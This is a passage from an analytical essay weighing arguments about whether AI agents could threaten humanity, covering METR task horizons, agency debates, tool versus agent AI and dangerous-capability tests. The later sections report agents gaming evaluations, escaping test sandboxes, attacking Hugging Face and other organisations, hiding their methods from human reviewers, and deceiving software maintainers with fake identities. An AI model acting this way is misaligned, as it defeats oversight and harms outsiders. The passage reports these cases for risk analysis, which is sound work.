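Four of the six predictions lie inside METR's error bars, but all six are too high. Part of the gap may come from METR's curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve shallower, and a shallower curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

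Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k), which allows the hazard to change during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He found no sign that larger models had a lower k. They made fewer errors throughout, but their hazard did not fall as steeply during a task as a person's does. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the data are limited.

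Ord was persuaded to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He now thinks agents do better on long tasks than his formula predicts and worse on short ones. This both weakens and supports the sceptic's case, because a takeover would need long tasks to succeed but would also consist of many short ones that must not fail.

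However, the declining hazard may be an illusion. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's overall success rate drops quickly over the first hour or two, as it fails the hard tasks, and then levels off. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, although the hazard within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if β is 1 or less, a curve like METR's cannot distinguish such a mix of tasks from a hazard that declines within each task, and shows that repeated runs of the same task can help. In METR's older data, the repeated runs of five leading models are evidence against a declining hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on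 how METR obtained the human times. So nobody yet knows whether agents recover well from their early mistakes or find some tasks much easier than others.

### A project that takes a year

A project that would take one skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours, is 125 half-lives long for an agent with a horizon of 16 hours. On Ord's original formula, the agent's chance of success is 2^−125, or about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷, so the sceptic can say that the agent is almost certain to fail.

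But the horizon is growing. It has to double about seven times to go from 16 hours to 2,000, which would take about 28 months at four months per doubling. An agent would then have a 50% chance of completing the project. By the same formula, an 80% chance would come about six months after that point, and a 99% chance about two years after it. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, reaching even a 50% chance would take about four years.

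These two calculations are compatible, because the first is about an agent of early 2026 and the second is about a trend. A sceptic can use the first to argue that no current agent could carry out a long plan alone. To conclude that no agent ever will, the sceptic also needs a reason to expect the trend to stop.

Even the first calculation is very uncertain, because it depends on the choice of curve. If we replace Ord's formula with a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, the chance of completing the year-long project rises from 1 in 4 × 10³⁷ to about 1 in 280,000. METR's own curve, with the slope that Mythos Preview's two horizons imply, gives about 1 in 50. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its data cannot show which curve is right for a 2,000-hour task. The choice of curve is also uncertain at very high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull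 curve as under METR's, and METR's author estimates that measuring it properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

The second calculation assumes that developers will keep lengthening the horizon at the present rate, although, as the previous section explained, spending on computing power can't keep growing as it has. It also assumes that a year-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. METR's author doubts this because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon should mean three years with a manager's feedback or without it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working year of 2,000 hours and says that the resulting date is an extrapolation, not a forecast that agents will replace products.

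The trend could also speed up. An AI that could do everything a person can would presumably have no limit on its horizon, so at some point the horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially. METR's author reports that one well-known forecasting model is extremely sensitive to this. Changing a single parameter, which describes how much harder each doubling is than the last, moves the model's date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. So far, extrapolations have underestimated progress. In 2025 the long-run trend put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030, but if the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it would reach that length around the middle of 2027.

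### Retries, checks and copies

People complete projects of thousands of hours even though individual people are unreliable. According to Ord, the professionals in METR's original data succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If that were a human half-life, a one-year project would be over 1,300 half-lives long, and people would almost never complete one. A METR author says that the professionals often failed for irrelevant reasons, so the figure understates what they can do. But people also divide long projects into parts, check each part, and redo the ones that go wrong.

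Agents could do the same. Suppose someone divides the 2,000-hour project into 250 parts of eight hours each. An agent with a 16-hour half-life completes each part about 71% of the time. If it can tell which parts have failed and retry them, it needs about 354 attempts on average instead of 250, and it will almost certainly finish. The same agent has practically no chance of completing the whole project in one attempt. Copies of the agent could also save time by working on separate parts at once.

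Dividing a long project into steps and retrying the ones that fail works only if the agent can recognise a failure, a failed attempt doesn't ruin anything else, and another attempt has a fresh chance of success. Software projects often meet the first two conditions, because the agent can run tests and restore an earlier version. A takeover would meet the conditions much less often. An agent could rehearse breaking into a computer on a copy of its software, but it couldn't rehearse persuading a particular general, and people who caught it trying would be on their guard the next time. Many projects are also hard to divide into steps. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so that later work makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

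There is good evidence that the third condition often fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would have produced at least one success on 97% of tasks. But no number of attempts would have produced a success on much more than two thirds of them. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a thousand copies may all fail at the same point.

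But the same result shows that agents can be very reliable on some fairly long tasks. A 50% success rate is a serious obstacle to long projects if the agent might fail at any task, but a much smaller one if the agent is nearly perfect at half of its tasks and can tell which half. Such an agent could build a plan from the tasks it does well.

### Do clear scores flatter agents?

METR needs tasks that a program can mark, but developers also train their models on such tasks. A METR author points out that this makes it hard to design an automatically marked test that does not exaggerate how well agents do on other tasks. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, a program might pass all its tests but still be unfit to use because nobody else could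 maintain it.

A clear score also gives agents something to cheat. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6 Astra, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The resulting horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

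| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so 270 hours is very implausible as a measure of honest work. Other models have the same problem. Metavert reports that in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

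A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. The right rule is less obvious when the question is whether a system could threaten humanity, because such a system would not keep to the rules, and finding an unguarded weakness in a computer is a useful skill for an attacker. But cheating on a test doesn't accomplish the task. An agent that tricks a scoring program into recording that it has trained a better model still has no better model to use. The figure of 270 hours is therefore some evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at finding weaknesses, but very little evidence of its ability to carry out a long plan.

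### Results on real work

A few studies give agents work that people wanted done and have people judge the results instead of scoring them automatically. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

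The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. For a project of that length, Ord's formula predicts a success rate of about 11% for GPT-5, based on METR's horizon of 3.6 hours. So GPT-5 did much worse on freelance work than its record on software tasks would suggest. Agents often produced poor work, left out parts of the job or delivered files that would not open. Many of the projects involved drawings, video or three-dimensional models, which agents of 2025 could barely inspect, so part of the shortfall came from poor vision rather than the length of the work. These agents are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, whose horizons METR can no longer measure.

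*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group at Princeton University that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, looks at dependability directly. It uses existing benchmarks instead of paid work, but it asks more than how often an agent succeeds. The group tested 14 models on questions that require web searches and other tools, and on simulated customer service. They used twelve measures of four qualities:

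- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its success
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

They found that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

This is compatible with METR's finding that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one, because an agent can fail less often overall and still be erratic in the cases where it fails. Hamilton's result suggests something similar, since newer models made fewer errors without getting closer to the human pattern of risk. An agent that can't predict its own failures can't restrict itself to the tasks it does well, which would be a serious handicap for anything trying to avoid detection. The handicap would be smaller if failures became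 rare enough, and the Princeton results give little reason to rule that out.

The longest piece of open-ended work in these studies is scientific research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' original authors, who knew the questions better than any ordinary reviewer would, to grade the results.

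The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and the authors may have favoured approaches like their own. But the failures do not look like LeCun's compounding errors, because the agents completed the engineering, which is the part of research with the most steps where a small mistake can ruin everything. They fell short in judging which ideas were worth pursuing and whether the evidence answered the question. Agents that can carry out longer well-defined tasks may still lack that judgement, and a system trying to outmanoeuvre humanity would need a great deal of it, because nobody would have defined its task in advance.

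## Must a dangerous system be an agent, and can machines be agents?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but were bad at judging which ideas mattered. Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, would expect this of any algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), he argues that only living things can be agents, and that the programs the industry calls agents merely imitate them. Other sceptics accept that machines can be agents but expect developers to build tools that advise people and leave decisions to them.

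### Why Jaeger thinks only organisms are agents

Jaeger defines an agent as something that sets and pursues its own goals. It does not have to think, so a bacterium swimming towards food qualifies. His argument that computer programs are not agents starts from self-production, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's chemistry makes its proteins and fats, and the proteins take their working shapes only in the right internal conditions. The cell's membrane, made of these same proteins and fats, maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. A cell dies if this process stops, so it has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. A program's goals, he argues, always come from whoever wrote its instructions, chose its data or set its target.

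Jaeger also argues from embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such division, because its genes specify the enzymes that read them. A program can affect the physical world only by influencing its users or by using devices that someone else has attached.

Jaeger also borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every possibility and rule is explicit. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are not well defined. He thinks an algorithm can never leave its small world, however much data it has.

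An organism in a large world has to pick out what matters before it can solve any problem. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this ability relevance realisation. What matters depends on the organism. A microscopic paramecium has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices that water is sticky and needs a streamlined body. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability, because an algorithm that searched for the relevant features would need limits on its search, finding those limits would take another search, and so on without end. They add that nothing is relevant to a program, because it has no needs.

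### Do his premises hold?

Jaeger is right that current AI systems do not produce themselves as cells do, but it is unclear why a system must do so to have goals. He concedes that people sometimes act against their own survival. Jaeger and colleagues also define natural agency as a capability "of a living system", which rules out machines from the start. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that theories that treat agency as a basic property of life risk "descriptive vitalism", meaning they name what is special about life without explaining it. This criticism is only partly fair to Jaeger, who explains how organisms come to have goals but does not show that nothing else could have them.

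People who give a system a goal also do not necessarily control what it learns to pursue. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that developers trained to win a simple video game race. During training it had always seen a shiny coin along the way, and it learned to go for the coin instead. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost.

An AI system's lack of a body gives little protection. People have already connected computers to power grids, factories and stock exchanges, and an attacker can use those connections without having built them. A program is also harder to get rid of because it is separate from its hardware. Jaeger observes that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting its performance, which nobody can do with an animal.

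The argument about endless searches is more interesting, but it applies only to something that has to work out what is relevant by reasoning. A bacterium has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins, so it never starts the series of searches. Training can do something similar for a neural network. Many networks have an attention mechanism, which learns from examples which parts of the input should count most towards the output, so nobody has to give it a definition of relevance.

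Jaeger could reply that such a network still works within a frame fixed by its designers and data, while organisms can change theirs. Experiments can test how well machines cope without a given frame, and the results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra did well in ARC Prize's games, which come without instructions but are small worlds, while the research agents were poor at judging what mattered. Poor results from one year's models cannot show that every algorithm will have the same weakness.

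### Agency as a way of behaving

Many AI researchers use a looser idea of agency, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. It owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1971 described a way of predicting behaviour he called the intentional stance. To predict a chess program's next move, it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and ask what a good player would do than to trace millions of instructions.

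Philosophers disagree about what the success of such predictions shows. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats that success as good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts only that the system behaves as if it were one. Jaeger and colleagues reject Dennett's approach for the same reason.

A test based on useful predictions would also count a thermostat as an agent, since one can predict what it does by saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired it so that its "heat" signal cooled the room, it would keep sending that signal as the room got colder, while a person with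 "heat" and "cool" buttons would soon try the other one.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this test and lists three conditions for functional agency: a system must generate actions, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends partly on how robustly a system pursues coherent goals in different environments. Language models are a difficult case. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention mathematically, but the definition assumes a system that makes robustly good use of a causal model of its environment, and it is unclear how far language models do this.

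Carlsmith's definition of an APS system is functional too, and it does not require the system to be alive or to have chosen its own goals. So even if Jaeger is right that no algorithm is a true agent, somebody could still build an APS system.

### A chess program and a computer worm

The chess program AlphaZero beats human players whichever definition of agency is correct. Jaeger would not count it as an agent, because it does not maintain itself and its developers chose its goal. On the functional view it is an agent, though only within chess. When researchers changed the rules, for example by banning castling, and trained it again, it learned to play the new game well. Strictly, the system that adapted was the program together with its training process.

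The Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a graduate student released on the internet in 1988, was not an agent on either view. It copied itself from computer to computer by a few fixed methods and could not invent others. Its author apparently meant no harm, but he had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on computers that seemed to have a copy already, and the copies piled up until thousands of machines were nearly unusable. Jaeger says that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a real agent. In a sense the worm did, but it did something its author had not intended and could not stop. The smallpox virus has no metabolism and cannot produce itself without a host cell, so it does not seem to be an agent in Jaeger's sense either, but it killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century.

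A dangerous thing need not be an agent. The Morris worm and smallpox both did harm without being agents, but programmers worked out how to stop the worm within days, and people eventually eradicated smallpox. Something that cannot adapt its plans has to do its damage before people find a defence. A system that could defeat humanity while people fought back would probably need functional agency, unless people did the planning for it or the harm came from many systems with no single agent among them.

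### Would imitated agency do less harm?

Hacking, persuasion and planning all work through information, so a good enough imitation of them has the same effects as the real thing, unlike a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet. An imitation of a chess move is a chess move, and a fraudulent email can empty a bank account even if the program that wrote it intended nothing. Jaeger also thinks imitation can do harm, and quotes Dennett's warning that counterfeit people are at least as serious a matter as counterfeit money.

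Imitated agency would be less dangerous if it broke down at critical moments. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares an AI system to a recording of court testimony, which can repeat a witness's words but is not bound, as the witness is, by the norms of testimony. It argues that the system's resemblance to an agent breaks down in novel situations, under pressure from adversaries, and when objectives conflict. A struggle with humanity would involve all three, so a permanent failure would seriously limit what such a system could do. But the studies the paper cites are from 2022 and 2023, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems. Calling their behaviour imitation does not settle whether the remaining failures are permanent, because that depends on how systems perform.

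A program that has no needs might also not resist being switched off. 80,000 Hours replies that a system would not need a survival instinct to resist, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. This is a dispute about motive. A system without a drive to survive might be less likely to attack people but could be just as capable of it.

### Tools that only advise

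Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could take the form of tools. Gwern Branwen quotes his explanation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best serve some aim. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it to the user, who may ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that general AI would probably work like Google Maps.

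But the two steps are also easy to join. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for the next step and carried it out. It was a poor agent that often got stuck in loops, because GPT-4 was not good at long tasks. A tool that made excellent long plans and revised them well would not have that weakness, so anyone who could build one would be most of the way to building a dangerous agent.

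*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being made into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan her resources allow. The AI is one of her most useful resources, so the best plan may well involve letting it act. She could refuse, but she would have to accept a worse plan.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a more detailed alternative, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Developers would build many systems, each of which performs a bounded task with a limited budget and then stops. A company that wanted a new vaccine might use one service to review the research, another to propose designs, a third to look for flaws in them and a fourth to plan the trials. People would choose among the results at each stage.

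These services would be comprehensive because some of them would develop new services for tasks that no existing system could do. Together they could therefore do almost anything a general intelligence could, even though no single system had general capability or long-term goals of its own. They could also speed up AI research, since people could automate one part of it after another without any system rewriting itself.

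Drexler's account is a good answer to the view that general capability requires a single artificial mind. It does not suggest that a threatening system is impossible, because services that can develop any AI system people ask for can also develop an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important.

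A system whose parts each have a limited task can still be an agent. Anthropic's research tool, for instance, has a lead agent that divides a question among other agents and decides what to do with their answers. Each of those agents has a limited task, but the whole system pursues a goal over many steps. Drexler's proposal is safer only if people make the decisions that connect the services, but leaving those decisions to another AI would save a great deal of time.

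### Will people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of advanced AI, and that supervising it will make up a growing share of human work. They do not expect a person to approve every action. In their view, a reviewer who has to do that ends up approving everything automatically, or else her company loses out to a less careful competitor. They put more trust in other kinds of control, such as:

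- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit
- permissions that give a system access only to what its task requires
- actions that people can reverse

They expect market forces to favour such controls, because a badly controlled system would make too many expensive mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has been careful, leads the industry. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence to operate, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after a poor safety record.

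Branwen thinks that competition pushes the other way. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a fraction h of the time goes on human review, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, and if review takes a tenth, the limit is a factor of ten. A company therefore gains more by removing the reviewer as the AI improves.

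People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly chose between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. 80,000 Hours reports that in medical diagnosis, too, AI has done better alone than with a human partner.

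Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. He says an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act. As he acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Language models are also partial evidence against him, since they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which involves no actions in the world. But developers later used training by reward to improve the models' reasoning, as he would have expected.

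Neither side's examples settle whether incentives favor autonomy or human control. In 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen cites the firm to show how fast trading leaves no time for human supervision. But the loss nearly destroyed the firm, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that poor control is bad for business. The case for control is weakest where slowness may be more dangerous than mistakes, as in war, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

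### What companies have sold

Companies now sell agents as well as tools. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the customer's behalf, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes, runs and corrects software. By February 2026 Salvaggio, a critic of AI companies, was describing an "agentic turn" in the industry in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). He observes that companies now sell agents as systems that build things rather than as systems that know things. Companies still sell plenty of tools for jobs like translation, but tools alone have not been enough for the market.

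Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up better, because people can control an agent without approving each of its steps. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a risky command, though users can turn this off. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But monitoring does not always work. In 2026, agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

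Unlike Jaeger's argument, the argument about tools concerns what people will choose to build, and several of its defenders do not dispute that a threatening system is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their doubts concern Carlsmith's later premises. Lowering his probability of strong incentives from 80% to 20% would reduce his original overall estimate from about 5% to about 1.3%. But the agents already on sale make 20% hard to defend, and restraint by most developers would not be enough if another built a threatening system and lost control of it.

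Jaeger's argument concerns what people can build. If it is correct, no program has goals of its own in the way a bacterium does. But a program could still plan, adapt and defeat its opponents, which are the abilities a threatening system would need.

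## What dangerous capabilities have been observed so far?

In defining advanced capability, Carlsmith lists hacking and persuasion among the tasks that confer power. Developers and government institutes now test models for both. They also test whether models can copy themselves to new computers or help people make biological weapons. Most of these tests use simulations or volunteers, but in 2026 some of the agents being tested attacked real organisations without being asked to.

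### Cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, starting with exploring it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed every step in 6 of 10.

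With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But completing the course at all is hard to reconcile with the view that small errors ruin long tasks. If all the steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, the system would have to get each step right about 98.4% of the time to succeed in 60% of attempts.

The simulated network had weaknesses and no defenders watching for intruders, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, whose staff might notice the attack partway through and disconnect the machines.

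On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

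This is a much higher standard than the one set by AISI's network, but OpenAI judged its own model against it. In August the company had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, which makes misuse harder but doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

There is also some evidence from real software. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* (2026) reports that in October a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for it. Chrome is among the most carefully defended programs in the world. But people ran that project, and Google can fix flaws that are reported to it. Even if an attacker kept such flaws secret and used them against hospitals or power grids, a great many people would survive to make repairs.

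### Biological weapons

OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which covers practical laboratory problems. o3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while the experts, who had internet access, answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly. The test does not involve doing any laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The difference was not statistically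 significant.

These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with access to models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, meaning no effect. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about small improvements and none about experts.

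Later models have raised more concern about help for experts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. Anthropic nevertheless judged that its own model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. No comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model has been published. In all these cases the model advises people, who still have to obtain materials, do the work and avoid the police. A system acting against humanity would need willing or deceived helpers, or robots that could do laboratory work.

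### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), involved almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

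Giving to a good cause costs little, and most people approve of it. Getting an officer to hand over weapons, or an engineer to ignore an alarm, means overcoming loyalty, fear of punishment and colleagues who argue back. The volunteers in these studies also had no reason to think the other party was an enemy. But an AI system can talk to millions of people at once, and may need only a few of them to agree.

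### Self-replication

A system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to switch off. AISI's RepliBench tests four parts of this ability: getting money and computing power, copying out the model's files, starting the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. AISI reported that success rates on simplified versions of such tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but said models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

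The caveat matters because a system has to do all four parts. If it had a 60% chance at each, its chance of doing all four would be about 13%. An average also hides the weakest part. In 2025 models could rent computers and copy out lightly protected files, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. Any escaped copy would also need expensive specialised chips for as long as it ran, and somebody would have to pay for them or fail to notice that they were in use.

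### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible as set. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

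METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in under a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work and shared what they found. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to try something that would help the others, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes.

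The agents had already found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, and were trying to learn how the evaluation graded them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the agents spent days hiding their method in case a human read the transcripts and disqualified them.

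Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data. It noticed the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

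The numbers are more trustworthy than the explanations of why the agents behaved as they did. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to one week of events and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. There were too many messages for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. One investigator called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

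### Other incidents in 2026

A METR report that May had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, invented results or covered their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table lists later disclosures in which agents affected outsiders. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes the wiki case and AISI's own accident. The Wikimedia, Medicare and police cases deserve more caution because they come from *Profitable Panic* on AI Central, a small blog.

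| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and posed as its administrator | Unauthorised edits |
| OpenAI | Edited Wikimedia sites and sent them millions of automated requests | No change to public content, but possibly a contribution to a partial outage |
| OpenAI | Opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site | Not reported |
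| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests | A malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Anthropic | Sent a website about unsolved murders a false tip | A spam filter caught it |
| AISI | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities | Deceptive messages to real people |

AISI's case is the most worrying of these because the agent combined hacking with deceiving strangers, though no damage was reported. It researched the people who maintained the software and invented several identities to win their approval. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI said it had never before seen an agent target real people in this way.

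Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* points out that an Anthropic model that hacked another company had wrongly treated the attack as part of a simulation, while OpenAI's model had represented its target as real. This difference matters a lot for judging a model's aims, but much less for judging what it can do, since the break-in worked either way.

Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes another rise in cyber incidents in November, but the affected organisations blamed most of them on AI overloading their systems or on hasty repairs rather than attacks. Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of the cases in the table.

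### Poor precautions or unwanted goals?

Security practitioners mostly blame carelessness. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that the agents used traditional methods, only faster or more skilfully. It recommends known precautions, such as better isolation and continuous monitoring.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is harsher. In an interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, he called the Hugging Face incident a total failure of the test environment and accused those responsible of "incompetence and negligence". He thinks it was reasonable to switch off the models' safety controls for a test, and compares this to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He objects to the image of a thousand conspirators, because OpenAI was running one program many times in parallel. He has suggested that something like AGI may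 already exist, but he puts human extinction by AI in the same class as an alien landing.

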